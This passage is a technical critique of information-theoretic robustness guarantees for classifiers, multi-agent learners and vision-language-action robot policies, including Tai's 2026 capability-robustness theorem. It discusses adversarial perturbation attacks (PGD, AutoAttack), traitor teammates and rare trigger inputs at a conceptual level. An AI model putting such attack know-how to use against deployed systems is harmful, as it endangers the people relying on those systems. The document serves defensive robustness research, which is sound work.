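Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, take the opposite approach and penalise dependence between the input and the features. They replace mutual information with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is easier to compute. HSIC uses kernels, functions that score how similar two items are. It measures whether pairs of similar inputs also tend to have similar features:

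HSIC(X,Z) = E[k(X,X′)·l(Z,Z′)] + E[k(X,X′)]·E[l(Z,Z′)] − 2E[a(X)·b(Z)].

Here X′ and Z′ are a second, independent draw of an input and its features, k and l are the two kernels, a(X) is the average similarity of X to other inputs, and b(Z) is the same for features. Suppose X is a fair bit and each kernel gives 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones. HSIC is then 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25 if Z is a copy of X, and zero if Z is an independent bit. Unlike a value in nats, HSIC depends on the choice of kernels.

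The training loss adds HSIC between the input and each layer, so that the network discards irrelevant detail, and subtracts HSIC between the label and each layer, so that it keeps what the task needs. The theorem covers a network with a single output h. It assumes that pixel values are independent Gaussian variables with the same variance σ², and that the output is continuous and bounded. For a small budget ε and d pixel values,

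average of |h(X + δ) − h(X)| ≤ c·d·ε·HSIC(X,Z) + terms that shrink faster than ε,

where c depends on the kernels, the size of the outputs and the spread of the inputs. This is meant as an upper limit on vulnerability. The argument runs as follows:

1. HSIC limits the covariance between any one pixel value, clipped at a cut-off, and the network's output.
2. For Gaussian inputs, Stein's identity makes the covariance between a pixel and the output equal to σ² times the output's average slope in that pixel.
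3. Adding up the slopes over all pixels and multiplying by ε limits the change that a small perturbation can cause.

The third step requires the average size of the slope, but the second gives only the average slope, in which positive and negative values cancel. Applying the same argument to −h, as the published proof does, doesn't close this gap because it only limits the size of the average slope. For example, if the output is |x|, the average slope is zero although the slope has size 1 almost everywhere.

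The gap affects the conclusion as well as the proof. A one-pixel network with output sin(100x), where x has mean 0 and variance 1, is a counterexample. Its output oscillates so quickly that similar inputs do not have noticeably similar outputs, and with Gaussian kernels of width 1 the HSIC is practically zero. With a cut-off at three standard deviations, the inequality in the proof would then limit the average size of the slope to less than 0.01, but the true average is about 64. Shifting x by 0.031 reverses the sign of the output and changes it by 1.27 on average, out of a possible 2. Low HSIC therefore does not guarantee low sensitivity to the small input changes that attackers use.

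Real images also violate the theorem's main assumption, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that inputs may not be Gaussian and say their claim is "not general enough".

Their experiments do not show a simple link between HSIC and robustness either. They trained ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, fixed the weight on the label term at 0.05, and varied the weight on the input term. They measured HSIC between the input and the last internal layer, and tested robustness against PGD at 8/255.

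| Weight on input term | HSIC with input | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither term used | 3.45 | 95.3% | 8.6% |
| 0.001 | 43.48 | 95.4% | 2.9% |
| 0.004 | 30.12 | 95.5% | 5.2% |
| 0.005 | 11.56 | 95.4% | 23.7% |
| 0.006 | 6.07 | 95.4% | 34.9% |
| 0.007 | 4.81 | 95.1% | 15.8% |
| 0.010 | 4.09 | 92.3% | 2.9% |

The most robust network depended more on its input than the ordinary one. As the weight rose from 0.001 to 0.006, HSIC fell and robustness improved, but beyond 0.006 HSIC kept falling and robustness collapsed. On handwritten digits, the input term alone lowered HSIC from 45.3 to 3.2, but accuracy under attack stayed at zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the label term is essential. This is plausible because the best CIFAR-10 network had a label HSIC of 8.30, against 4.76 for the ordinary one. But the theorem has no label term, so it can't explain the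 result.

The gains were smaller when the network also trained on attacked images. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 44.5% with one training method and from 49.38% to 49.43% with another.

### Restricting the features that the classifier reads

*H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the HSIC penalty but applies it to only part of the encoder's output. The method learns a mask that divides the features into a salient group, which the classifier uses, and a non-salient group, which it does not use. The loss penalises HSIC between the input and the salient features, and between the label and the non-salient features. It also pulls salient features of the same class together and pulls the non-salient features of all images towards a common average.

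Their theorem covers any number of classes and lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for each image. The inputs are Gaussian but cut off at a distance R from the origin, which suits pixels better because pixel values have limits. For perturbations of Euclidean length at most r, the average movement of the class scores is at most

r·R·B·√(K·s)·(L·R + ‖φ(0)‖)·HSIC / (σ²·κ) + terms that shrink faster than r.

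K is the number of classes, s the number of salient features, B a cap on the weights of the last layer, and κ a constant set by the kernels. L is the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch the distance between two inputs. The new factor is √s, so cutting the number of salient features from 400 to 16 makes the limit five times smaller.

The sine example also contradicts this inequality. With the input cut off at three standard deviations, L is 100 but HSIC is below 10⁻⁸. With Gaussian kernels, the inequality then limits the average slope to about 0.00001, but the actual average slope is still about 64.

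The same assumptions also give a simpler bound. If the encoder stretches distances by at most L and the weights of the last layer are at most B, the class scores can't move by more than r·B·L·√(K·s). This holds for every image and any distribution, and it includes the same factor √s. Even in the most favourable case, where φ(0) is zero, the HSIC bound is lower only if HSIC/κ is below σ²/R². A Gaussian vector with d independent coordinates has a typical length of σ√d, so R²/σ² is at least about d unless the cut-off removes most of the distribution. For the 224 × 224 colour images in the experiments, d is 150,528.

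The experiments give better support to the method than to the theorem. In one, a network had to name the left digit in an image of two digits, and PGD then attacked the right digit with a very large budget. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 31.8%, while that of H-SPLID fell from 97.1% to 87.5%. Another used photographs of bears, elephants, giraffes and zebras from the COCO dataset. None of the networks trained on attacked images, and these are the results for attacks on the whole image at 2/255:

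| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 98.1% | 34.2% | 20.9% |
| HSIC penalty of Wang and colleagues | 97.1% | 41.9% | 25.2% |
| H-SPLID | 97.9% | 58.9% | 48.8% |

The AutoAttack figures are more reliable. PGD used steps of about 4/255, twice the whole budget in this comparison, and other results suggest that it often missed the worst perturbation. When PGD was applied to a block of background pixels, the accuracy of a network trained with weight decay rose from 43.9% at a budget of 25/255 to 76.9% at 255/255, even though a larger budget can't make a perfect attack less effective.

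A further comparison tested the parts of the loss separately. Accuracy against PGD on the whole image was 35.3% with the ordinary loss, 44.1% with the terms that divide the features, 45.9% with the HSIC terms, and 58.4% with the full loss. Both parts helped, so lower dependence on the input doesn't explain all of the improvement.

### Classifiers that add noise

Networks with internal noise have a sounder guarantee. In 2019 Pinot and colleagues bounded the gap between a noisy classifier's ordinary error rate and its error rate under attack. (Their 2021 paper on randomized classifiers bounds the same gap.) They measure how far an attack moves the output distribution by the Rényi divergence, a family of divergences with an order λ:

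D_λ(P‖Q) = (1/(λ − 1)) · ln Σ Q(y)·(P(y)/Q(y))^λ.

The Rényi divergence of order λ approaches the Kullback-Leibler divergence as λ approaches 1, and it never decreases as λ grows. For a layer with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and worst-case shift Δ, the earlier bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence is multiplied by λ, giving λΔ²/(2σ²). This bound still holds after the later layers.

Let ρ be the limit on the divergence for every permitted perturbation, and H(x) the entropy of the predicted label for a clean image x. Then

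error under attack − ordinary error ≤ 1 − e^(−ρ) · average of e^(−H(x)).

To see why, draw one label from the clean output distribution P and independently draw another from the attacked distribution Q. An attack can turn a correct prediction into an error only if the two labels differ. They agree with probability Σ P(y)Q(y), which is the average of Q(y) over labels drawn from P. This average is at least the exponential of the average of log Q(y), which equals e^(−H(x) − D(P‖Q)), and D(P‖Q) is at most ρ.

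The independent draws make the bound loose when the output is uncertain, because two draws from the same distribution can also differ. A more direct argument avoids this by treating an error as an event. An attack can't raise an event's probability by more than the total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality limits to √(ρ/2). The table compares the two limits for ρ = 0.02 and ten classes.

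| Clean output | Entropy | Limit from entropy | Limit from total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| one label with certainty | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 90% on one label, the rest spread evenly | 0.545 nats | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| all labels equally likely | 2.303 nats | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The entropy version is better when the clean prediction is nearly certain. When the prediction is uniform, it is so loose that it would allow a gap of 0.9 even if ρ were zero and the attack had no effect. Both versions are upper limits on vulnerability and hold for any distribution of images, so the practical choice is to compute both and use the smaller.

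Pinot and colleagues tested noise added to CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. Because the noise makes the network's output random, the attack averaged over 80 draws of the noise at each step. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowered clean accuracy from 95.8% to 82.4% and raised accuracy under PGD from 38.4% to 58.7%. With a standard deviation of 0.32, clean accuracy was 87.6% and accuracy under PGD was 56.6%. A network trained on attacked images reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.6% under PGD.

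These figures may overstate the benefit of the noise. The unprotected network's 38.4% accuracy under PGD suggests a weak attack, since Zhu and colleagues found values near zero at a similar budget. Pinot and colleagues also note that averaging over many more draws would reduce the advantage.

The measured robustness may be real, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any of it at this budget. PGD could change each of the 3,072 pixel values by 0.06, roughly 8/255 on the usual scale, which allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 3.3. With noise of 0.5, ρ is then 22 nats, and e^(−22) is practically zero, so the bound allows accuracy under attack to fall to zero. For ρ to be as low as 0.02, the attacker would have to be limited to changing each pixel value by 0.0018, about a quarter of one colour level in an ordinary image file.

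### Information between histories and actions

Attackers can also change what a system observes by taking part in the same task. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023; journal version 2025) studies teams of learning agents in which some members may turn adversarial. The method penalises the mutual information between agents' histories (everything they have observed and done so far) and their actions. According to the paper's theorem, reducing this information raises a lower bound on the team's robustness. The intuition is that an adversarial agent can influence its teammates only through what they observe, so agents that react less are harder to mislead.

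The proof assumes that all histories are equally likely, which the paper concedes may not hold. This is a demanding assumption. For example, if an agent chooses among four moves ten times and its history is the list of those moves, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories. If the agent prefers one move 97% of the time at every step, the history in which it always makes that move has a probability of 74% instead of one in a million. In this game, the assumption holds only if the agent moves completely at random, so any agent that has learned to prefer some moves violates it.

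The error matters most in the situations the method is meant to handle. Suppose an agent always retreats if a teammate deserts and otherwise holds its position. If half of all possible histories contain a desertion and all are equally likely, the information between history and action is ln 2 = 0.693 nats, and the penalty strongly discourages this reaction. If desertions occur in one training game in a thousand, the information is only 0.008 nats. The penalty is then almost 90 times smaller, but a traitor can still cause the retreat at will by deserting. Rare trigger images present the same problem.

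Even if the assumption held, an average over so many histories would reveal little about any one of them. With N equally likely histories, the divergence between the agent's behaviour after one history and its average behaviour can be as large as N times the mutual information. To guarantee that this divergence stays below 0.02 nats for every history in the ten-move game, the mutual information would have to be below 0.00000002 nats. An agent that unresponsive would also ignore a teammate who really needed help. The penalty may still be useful in training, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent is robust against a traitor who deliberately produces rare histories.

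### Worst cases and averages

A guarantee can take the worst case over the attacker's choices and still average over the images.

| Result | Attacker's choice | Inputs | Limit on vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root bound from control capacity | any permitted perturbation | each image separately | upper |
| Zhu and colleagues | worst perturbation for each image | average over images | lower |
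| Wang and colleagues | one perturbation for all images | average over Gaussian inputs | upper, but the proof has a gap |
| Miklautz and colleagues | any perturbation for each image | average over cut-off Gaussian inputs | upper, but the sine example contradicts it |
| Pinot and colleagues | worst perturbation for each image | average over images | upper |
| Multi-agent regularisation | adversarial teammates | average over equally likely histories | upper |

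The bound for noisy classifiers is the easiest to strengthen. If ρ bounds the divergence at every image, the same argument applies to each image separately, and the rise in that image's error probability is at most the smaller of 1 − e^(−ρ − H(x)) and √(ρ/2). The noise formula gives such a ρ whenever Δ is a proven worst-case shift.

For the HSIC results, the average can't be removed this way. Miklautz and colleagues limit how many inputs are sensitive by using the fact that a non-negative quantity with an average of 0.1 can exceed 1 for at most 10% of inputs. Even if the underlying inequality held, this would limit the number of vulnerable images without identifying them or limiting the damage to each. As with average control capacity, one image in a hundred could still be fully vulnerable. An attacker can wait for such an image, since a robot that processes ten frames a second would meet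 one about every ten seconds.

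## The 2026 theorem on capability and robustness in robot policies

Defences against adversarial perturbations often make a network worse on clean images. According to Tai, fine-tuning a vision-language-action model on attacked images typically recovers 10% to 50% of the robustness that the attack removed, but lowers performance on clean tasks by 5% to 15%. Tai's preprint, which reached its fourth version on 30 May 2026, presents a theorem as proof that this trade-off has a floor, which would mean that no training method could eliminate it. The copyright line names the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which runs a major conference, but the line comes with the association's author template and isn't evidence of peer review.

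### Statement and proof

Besides the clean action A and the attacked action Ã, Tai's theorem uses A*, the action that an expert took in a recorded demonstration. Capability is I(A*;A), the amount that the policy's action reveals about the expert's. Robustness is I(A;Ã) − I(A;δ), the information shared by the clean and attacked actions minus a leakage term. The theorem states that

I(A*;A) + I(A;Ã) − I(A;δ) ≤ H(A*) + I(X;X̃).

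The right side, which we can call the joint limit, is the entropy of the expert's actions plus the retained information. The proof has three steps:

1. Capability equals H(A*) − H(A*|A). The uncertainty H(A*|A) can't be negative, so capability is at most H(A*).
2. The clean action depends only on X and the attacked action only on X̃. Two uses of the data processing inequality give I(A;Ã) ≤ I(A;X̃) ≤ I(X;X̃).
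3. The leakage I(A;δ) can't be negative, so subtracting it can't raise the left side.

Adding the three results gives the theorem. The proof uses no special property of robots, images or small perturbations. Tai points out that it also covers attacks that transform the image in ways other than adding δ, as long as the attacked action depends only on the transformed image. Tai leaves out attacks on the training data, backdoors, and changes in the distribution of images.

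For policies that use random numbers to choose actions, Tai also assumes that the numbers behind the attacked action are independent of the clean image, the clean action and the perturbation. Without this assumption, step 2 can fail. Suppose a policy ignores the image and uses a random number to pick one of four equally likely moves. If it uses the same number in both runs, the clean and attacked actions share 1.386 nats of mutual information, even if the attack has completely erased the image.

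The attacker also must not see which action the policy sampled on the clean image. An attacker who saw it could encode it in the perturbation, and the attacked image would then contain information about A that X does not. Tai's stated conditions for random policies don't rule this out. *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening* (2026), which uses the same proof for language models that write code, rules it out by allowing the altered prompt to depend on the original prompt but not on the random numbers that produced the original code. The gap doesn't affect OpenVLA as Tai tested it, because that policy always takes its most probable action.

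### What the leakage term subtracts

Tai included the term I(A;δ) so that a policy would get no credit for copying the perturbation into its action. The term achieves this because, if the attacked action depends on δ alone, the data processing inequality gives I(A;Ã) ≤ I(A;δ), so the policy's robustness is at most zero.

The policy computes the clean action A from the unaltered image, so A can't contain a copy of δ. A and δ are related only if the attacker looks at the image before choosing δ. If the attacker doesn't look, the leakage term is zero, but copying also earns no credit.

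The term also lowers the measured robustness of policies that resist the attack. Suppose a robot sees one of four equally likely scenes, each of which calls for a different move. The attacker adds a different faint pattern to each scene, but the policy ignores it and always makes the correct move. The clean and attacked actions then share 1.386 nats of mutual information. But the pattern identifies the scene, and hence the move, so I(A;δ) is also 1.386 nats and the policy's measured robustness is zero.

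Gradient attacks generally cause this problem. A fixed procedure that computes δ from 49,152 pixel values usually produces a different δ for each image. The perturbation then determines the clean action of a deterministic policy, so I(A;δ) equals H(A). Since I(A;Ã) can't exceed H(A), no policy can score above zero.

Tai's experiments avoid this outcome because they replace δ with a single number, the largest change to any pixel. This number is the same for every image if the attack always changes at least one pixel by the full budget, and Tai's estimates of the leakage were indistinguishable from zero. Tai chose this summary because subtracting less makes the left side larger, which tests the inequality more strictly. However, it also makes the reported robustness in effect just I(A;Ã), without the protection against copying.

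### Binned actions, repeated steps and fixed encoders

The theorem requires a finite set of actions. For continuous actions, the differential entropy of A* can be negative. For example, an action distributed uniformly over an interval of width 0.1 has a differential entropy of ln 0.1 = −2.30 nats, even though a policy that reproduces it exactly has infinite mutual information with it. Tai's corollary on discretised actions therefore rounds the actions into bins and replaces H(A*) with the entropy of the rounded expert action, which is at most the logarithm of the number of bins.

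Tai infers that policies with binned actions have a tighter capability ceiling than continuous ones, and expects the trade-off to appear earlier in binned policies. But the number of bins depends partly on how the actions are measured. With 256 bins for each of seven coordinates, the highest possible entropy is 38.8 nats, and with 16 bins it is 19.4. An engineer can record the same robot's movements with either grid, so the ceiling can differ by a factor of two with no change in the robot's behavior.

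The same 38.8 nats limits robustness, so the two scores can't add up to more than 77.6 nats for any image or attack. Tai's corollary doesn't use this limit. It keeps the retained information term, I(X;X̃), whose pixel-level ceilings are in the thousands of nats.

Another corollary covers a robot that acts T times. It applies the theorem at each step, given the clean images and actions so far, and adds the results:

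total capability + total robustness ≤ Σ [H(A*ₜ | past) + I(Xₜ;X̃ₜ | past)].

This sum leaves out how errors build up, because the corollary has the robot continue from the clean history at every step. If an attack makes the robot knock over a cup at step 3, the images from step 4 onward show a spilled cup, and the clean history no longer describes the robot's situation. Tai's test also continued from the clean history at every step, since it used recorded image sequences instead of a simulator.

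Tai also evaluated the right side without conditioning on the past, as an upper limit. This is valid for the entropy, because knowledge of the past can't raise it on average. It is valid for the retained information if the perturbation of each frame depends only on that frame, but it can fail if the attacker remembers earlier frames. Suppose each frame is a fair bit, independent of the others, and the attacker flips the current bit whenever the previous one was 1. The attacked bit alone carries no information about the clean bit, but together with the previous frame it determines the clean bit, so the conditional information is 0.693 nats.

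The corollary for a fixed encoder replaces I(X;X̃) with I(φ(X);φ(X̃)). The proof is the same, except that step 2 starts from the features. If an engineer keeps OpenVLA's encoder and retrains only the layers after it, the new policy has the same limit as the old one, as long as the attacked images stay the same. If an attacker recomputes the perturbations for the new policy, the attacked images change, and so does the limit.

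### Whether capability and robustness compete

The theorem doesn't imply Tai's conclusion that any change to a policy's architecture "must trade capability against robustness within a fixed budget". Steps 1 and 2 limit capability and robustness separately, and the last step only adds the two limits. If a van can carry at most five people and at most 50 litres of fuel, people plus litres can't exceed 55, but adding a fifth passenger doesn't reduce how much fuel the van can carry.

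In Tai's own example of an attainable limit, capability and robustness reach their maxima at the same time. The correct action is the image itself, the perturbation is independent of the image, and the policy is the identity, which outputs whatever it receives. Capability then equals H(A*) and robustness equals I(X;X̃). A real trade-off would require the largest possible sum of the two to be smaller than the sum of their separate maxima, and the example shows that it isn't.

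For example, a gripper must move to the position shown in an image, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. An attacker adds 0 or 1 to the position at random. The identity policy has a capability of 1.386 nats. The attacked position retains 0.866 nats about the original, all of which reaches the action, so robustness is 0.866 nats. Capability and robustness sum to 2.253 nats, exactly the joint limit. The gripper still goes to the wrong position half the time because the policy passes the attacker's change straight to the action.

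Tai calls this example degenerate and argues that the limit can be reached only with "oblivious noise", perturbations chosen without looking at the image. But a network can also reach the limit against an adaptive attacker. In the earlier example with four scenes and a faint stripe, the attacker has to look at the image to set the stripe, because the required change depends on whether a stripe is already there. If the correct action is to report the scene, the network that does so has a capability of 1.386 nats and a robustness of 1.386 nats. There is no leakage, because the stripe is independent of the scene, and the network reaches the joint limit of 2.773 nats. It is also useful and completely stable, which makes it a better counterexample to the trade-off than the identity policy.

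The two scores even tend to rise together. Neither can exceed H(A), the entropy of the policy's clean actions, so a policy must vary its actions to score well on either.

Tai also argues that any technique that raises robustness without adding information about the expert's action must lower capability. This would follow only for a policy already at the joint limit, because both scores can rise below it. OpenVLA's measured scores add up to less than 11 nats, far below the lowest joint limits that Tai computed at the encoder.

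The proof in *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening* limits capability by the entropy of the correct code, and limits the information shared between the original and altered outputs by the information shared between the two prompts. These limits alone don't force a trade-off between capability and the information the outputs share either.

Accuracy and robustness do trade off for some kinds of data. Tai names *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) as the closest earlier work, and says it proves that the two conflict for binary classifiers under specific data distributions.

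A robot at a junction must turn left or right, and each is correct equally often. A large sign points the correct way 90% of the time, and an attacker can't alter it. A faint line on the floor always points the correct way, but the attacker can reverse it. A policy that follows the line is right 100% of the time on clean images and 0% of the time under attack. One that follows the sign is right 90% of the time in both cases. A policy can also follow the line in a fraction q of the cases where the two disagree, and the sign in the rest. Its accuracy is then 90% + 10%·q on clean images and 90%·(1 − q) under attack, so each percentage point of clean accuracy above 90% lowers accuracy under attack by nine points. No policy can reach both 100% on clean images and 90% under attack.

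This conflict appears in Tai's quantities, but the joint limit does not contribute to it. If the attacker always reverses the line, the change itself reveals which way the line originally pointed.

| Policy | Capability | I(A;Ã) | Leakage | Robustness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| follows the line | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| follows the sign | 0.368 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |

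The joint limit is 1.711 nats, about one nat above either sum. The conflict comes from the images, where the more accurate cue is also easier to attack. A theorem about robot policies would need to assume something similar to yield a trade-off, but Tai's theorem holds for any distribution of images and expert actions. The losses from adversarial fine-tuning may come from such a conflict or from a poor training method, and the theorem can't be used to determine which.

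### High robustness scores for policies that always fail

Control capacity doesn't appear in the theorem, so the theorem gives no upper limit on how far an attacker can move the output. Tai sometimes treats the retained information, which the attack has left intact, as if it were the attacker's resource, and describes most of the slack as "budget the attacker cannot convert into action-space deviation".

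The same confusion affects a formula in the preprint. For attacks whose Euclidean length is at most ε, Tai gives the bound (d/2)·ln(1 + ε²/σ²ₓ) on I(X;X̃), where d is the number of pixel values. At ε = 0 this formula gives zero retained information, although the attacked image is then identical to the clean one. The bound also rises with ε, whereas Tai writes that retained information shrinks. The formula fits the other channel, in which the perturbation is the message.

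Step 2 does give a valid lower limit on vulnerability. Suppose a policy uses four moves equally often on clean images, and an attack reduces the retained information to 0.2 nats. By Fano's inequality, the attacked move can match the clean one at most 55% of the time, however the policy works. An attack that destroys enough information will therefore disrupt every policy whose actions vary. For four moves, the limit rules out nothing unless the retained information is below 1.386 nats.

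The score is harder to interpret, because mutual information doesn't measure whether two actions are the same. A constant policy scores zero, as noted earlier, and a nearly constant one also scores low. If a robot makes one move 97% of the time and each of three others 1% of the time, and no attack ever changes its choice, its robustness is at most 0.168 nats. A robot that uses the four moves equally often, but that an attack diverts to a random wrong move 30% of the time, scores 0.446 nats if there is no leakage, more than twice as much.

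A policy can also reach the maximum even if it always acts wrongly under attack. In the example of the robot with four scenes and four correct moves, suppose the attacker adds the same faint pattern to every image. The pattern makes the policy choose the next move in the list: forward instead of left, right instead of forward, and so on, with the last move replaced by left. Every attacked action is wrong, but the clean action can be worked out exactly from it, so I(A;Ã) is 1.386 nats. The leakage is zero because the perturbation is always the same. Capability is also 1.386 nats, so the policy reaches the joint limit of 2.773 nats.

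Galloway and colleagues produced nearly this pattern in real networks with their attack on house numbers. Tai excludes policies with backdoors. The policy in the example resembles one, but its flaw could arise without anyone planting it. The theorem covers every function from images to actions, including this policy.

The table puts these cases next to each other, for four equally likely scenes.

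| Policy | Perturbation | Capability | Robustness | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always the same move | any | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| always correct | one pattern for all scenes | 1.386 | 1.386 | 100% |
| one move off when the pattern appears | one pattern for all scenes | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0% |
| always correct | a different pattern for each scene | 1.386 | 0 | 100% |

The policies in the second and third rows have the same score, although one always succeeds under attack and the other always fails. The second and fourth rows describe the same policy behaving the same way, but its score falls from the maximum to zero only because the attacker used different patterns. The share of correct actions or completed tasks under attack is therefore a better measure of a robot's robustness, even though it depends on the task.

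### Slack as a common scale for defences

Part of Tai's case for the theorem is that it would make defences easier to compare. Robustness figures from different papers are hard to compare because tasks and attack budgets differ, and a ceiling that holds for every policy would give them a common reference point. Tai proposes that papers also report the slack, which is the joint limit minus the sum of capability and robustness. Two policies that both have 2.0 nats of robustness aren't equivalent, Tai argues, if one is 0.1 nats below its limit and the other is 3.0 nats below. A paper could then report, for instance, that a defence had reduced the slack by 60% at an attack budget of 4/255.

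The joint limit is the same for every policy only if the attack is the same. Tai allows δ to depend on the policy, as it does in any gradient attack, and then I(X;X̃) also depends on the policy. In the stripe example, an attacker facing the network that reports the stripe will randomise the stripe, which reduces I(X;X̃) to 1.386 nats. An attacker facing the network that reports the scene can achieve nothing and may leave the image alone, in which case all 2.079 nats remain. If the scene is the correct action, the joint limit is then 2.773 nats for the first network and 3.466 for the second.

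A limit that covers every attack within the budget would have to use the most information that any of them leaves. One permitted attack is to change nothing, which leaves the full entropy of the images, H(X). The ceiling for all attacks is therefore H(A*) + H(X), and it doesn't fall as the budget grows. Tai's argument that larger budgets tighten the limit applies only to particular attacks that use the extra freedom to destroy information, although Tai says the pixel-level ceiling covers all permitted perturbations.

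With a fixed attack, slack can be compared between policies, but it barely depends on what they do. For example, the robot with four moves could have a retained information of 3,900 nats, about Tai's pixel-level ceiling for OpenVLA at 8/255. A perfect policy that no attack can disturb has a capability and a robustness of at most 1.386 nats each. Its slack is 3,898.6 nats, only 0.07% less than the 3,901.4 nats for a robot that never moves. The remaining slack is image detail that four moves can't express, so the perfect policy can't be improved even though its slack is large.

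A stronger attack can also make the slack look better. When Tai doubled the budget from 8/255 to 16/255, the pixel-level ceiling fell by about 1,000 nats, and the slack fell with it. Losing all of the policy's robustness could have added at most 38.8 nats back to the slack. Tai advises researchers to report slack at the attack budget they expect in deployment. This prevents comparisons across budgets but doesn't make slack more sensitive to the policy.

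The encoder-level version reduces the excess, but its limit changes with the encoder and the defence. Tai warns that ranking defences by encoder-level slack alone is misleading, because a defence can raise both the measured robustness and the slack. Tai recommends that papers report the two together.

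## Tests on models whose true information is known

Slack can be calculated exactly only in a model where every term has a formula. Tai built one from Gaussian variables and linear maps. A random Gaussian vector X stands in for the image, and the actions of the expert and the policy are linear functions of it with independent Gaussian noise added:

A* = W*X + ξ*, A = WX + ξ.

The perturbation δ is Gaussian noise with variance ε² in each coordinate, so ε is a typical size, not a strict limit. The covariance matrices determine every entropy and mutual information in this model, so any difference between an estimate and the exact value is due to the estimator.

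### 252 configurations without a violation

Tai tested every combination of three input dimensions (4, 7 and 16), two action dimensions (3 and 7), two levels of policy noise and seven perturbation sizes from 0 to 2, using three random seeds for each, for a total of 252 runs. The slack was never negative, whether Tai computed it exactly or estimated it with a neural network.

The exact result depended on the choice of noise level, because the theorem doesn't cover continuous actions, whose entropy can be negative. Tai set the standard deviation of the expert's noise to 0.3, which gives a differential entropy of 0.215 nats per coordinate and keeps the remaining uncertainty about the expert's action positive. Below a standard deviation of 0.242, the entropy of the noise is negative and the inequality can fail. For example, with one coordinate, an input variance of 1, noise of 0.1 in both actions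 and a perturbation of size 2, capability exceeds the expert's entropy by 0.54 nats. Robustness and retained information are both about 0.11 nats, and the sum is 0.54 nats above the joint limit. Such a violation wouldn't refute the theorem, but it shows that the 252 successes are weak evidence for it.

The slack shrank as the noise grew, mainly because the noise destroyed retained information. If seven input coordinates each have a variance of 1, retained information falls from 21.0 nats at ε = 0.05 to 0.78 nats at ε = 2. Tai reports a slack of about 352 nats at ε = 0 and attributes it to the expert's entropy. But an unaltered continuous input retains infinite information, so a finite figure must come from a numerical cut-off.

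The estimated values were less orderly than the exact ones. After a correction for multiple tests, the estimated slack was significantly above zero in only 52 of the 84 settings, and Tai attributes the other 32 to variation between seeds. In one group, with seven inputs, seven actions and policy noise of 1, estimated robustness rose from 0.53 nats at ε = 0.05 to 1.12 at ε = 0.5, then fell to 0.57 at ε = 2. This rise can't be real, although Tai treats it as real and explains that the joint limit fell faster. Enlarging the independent perturbation amounts to adding noise, which by the data processing inequality can't increase the information that the two actions share, and the leakage is zero throughout. The errors in the estimates at ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.5 must therefore add up to at least 0.59 nats, which is more than the first estimate itself.

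### Policies built to approach the limit

Tai also looked for policies that use as much of the joint limit as possible. These policies multiply the expert's linear map by a gain α and add a little noise. Tai tested 216 combinations of dimensions, perturbation size and seed. For each, Tai sorted the values of each action coordinate into 32 bins, drew 100,000 samples, tried four gains and three noise levels, and kept the best result. The median share of the joint limit was between 41% and 52%, depending on ε. The highest share was 93.4%, with two inputs, seven action coordinates, a gain of 30 and the smallest perturbation. Six cases reached 80% or more. Policies with more inputs than action coordinates never exceeded 50%.

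According to Tai, the policies achieved this against "adaptive (PGD-style) noise", which would show that the limit is nearly attainable even when the attacker looks at the image. The description of the runs doesn't support the label. They take place in the same Gaussian model, in which δ is random noise of variance ε², and Tai describes no step that computes δ from the input or the policy. There is no gradient and no search for a harmful direction. The runs therefore show how close a linear policy can come to the limit under random noise. (A policy can reach the limit against an attacker who looks at the image, as the stripe example showed, but these runs aren't evidence of it.)

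Fifteen further cases tested the leakage term with a policy that copies the perturbation:

A = (1 − λ)WX + λδ + ξ.

The share λ ranged from 0 to 0.99. At λ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the clean and attacked actions shared 6.39 nats of information, which alone would look like robustness, but subtracting the leakage of 8.66 nats gave a score of −2.27. Tai concludes that the leakage term is needed to restore the inequality.

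These policies fall outside the theorem because their clean action depends on a perturbation that hasn't been applied yet. The leakage term doesn't restore the inequality for them in general. Suppose the image and the perturbation δ are independent fair bits, and the attack flips the image bit when δ is 1. The attacked bit then retains no information about the clean one. A policy that also reads δ can undo the flip, so it can output both the clean bit and δ in either run. Its two actions share 1.386 nats, and 0.693 nats remain after subtracting the leakage term. If the expert always takes the same action, the joint limit is zero and the policy exceeds it.

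### When the Gaussian formula is an upper limit

In the simulations the Gaussian formula, ½ ln(1 + σ²ₓ/σ²_δ) per coordinate, gives the retained information exactly (σ²_δ is the variance of the perturbation). Tai also uses it as a ceiling for real images under gradient attacks, which don't satisfy its condition that the noise be independent of the image. That condition matters because, in general,

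I(X;X̃) = h(X̃) − h(δ|X),

where h is differential entropy. The formula puts the full entropy of Gaussian noise in place of h(δ|X), which subtracts too much if the image helps to determine δ. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) uses the formula as an upper limit for patches of images in diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The limit is valid there because the noise comes from a random number generator and has nothing to do with the image.

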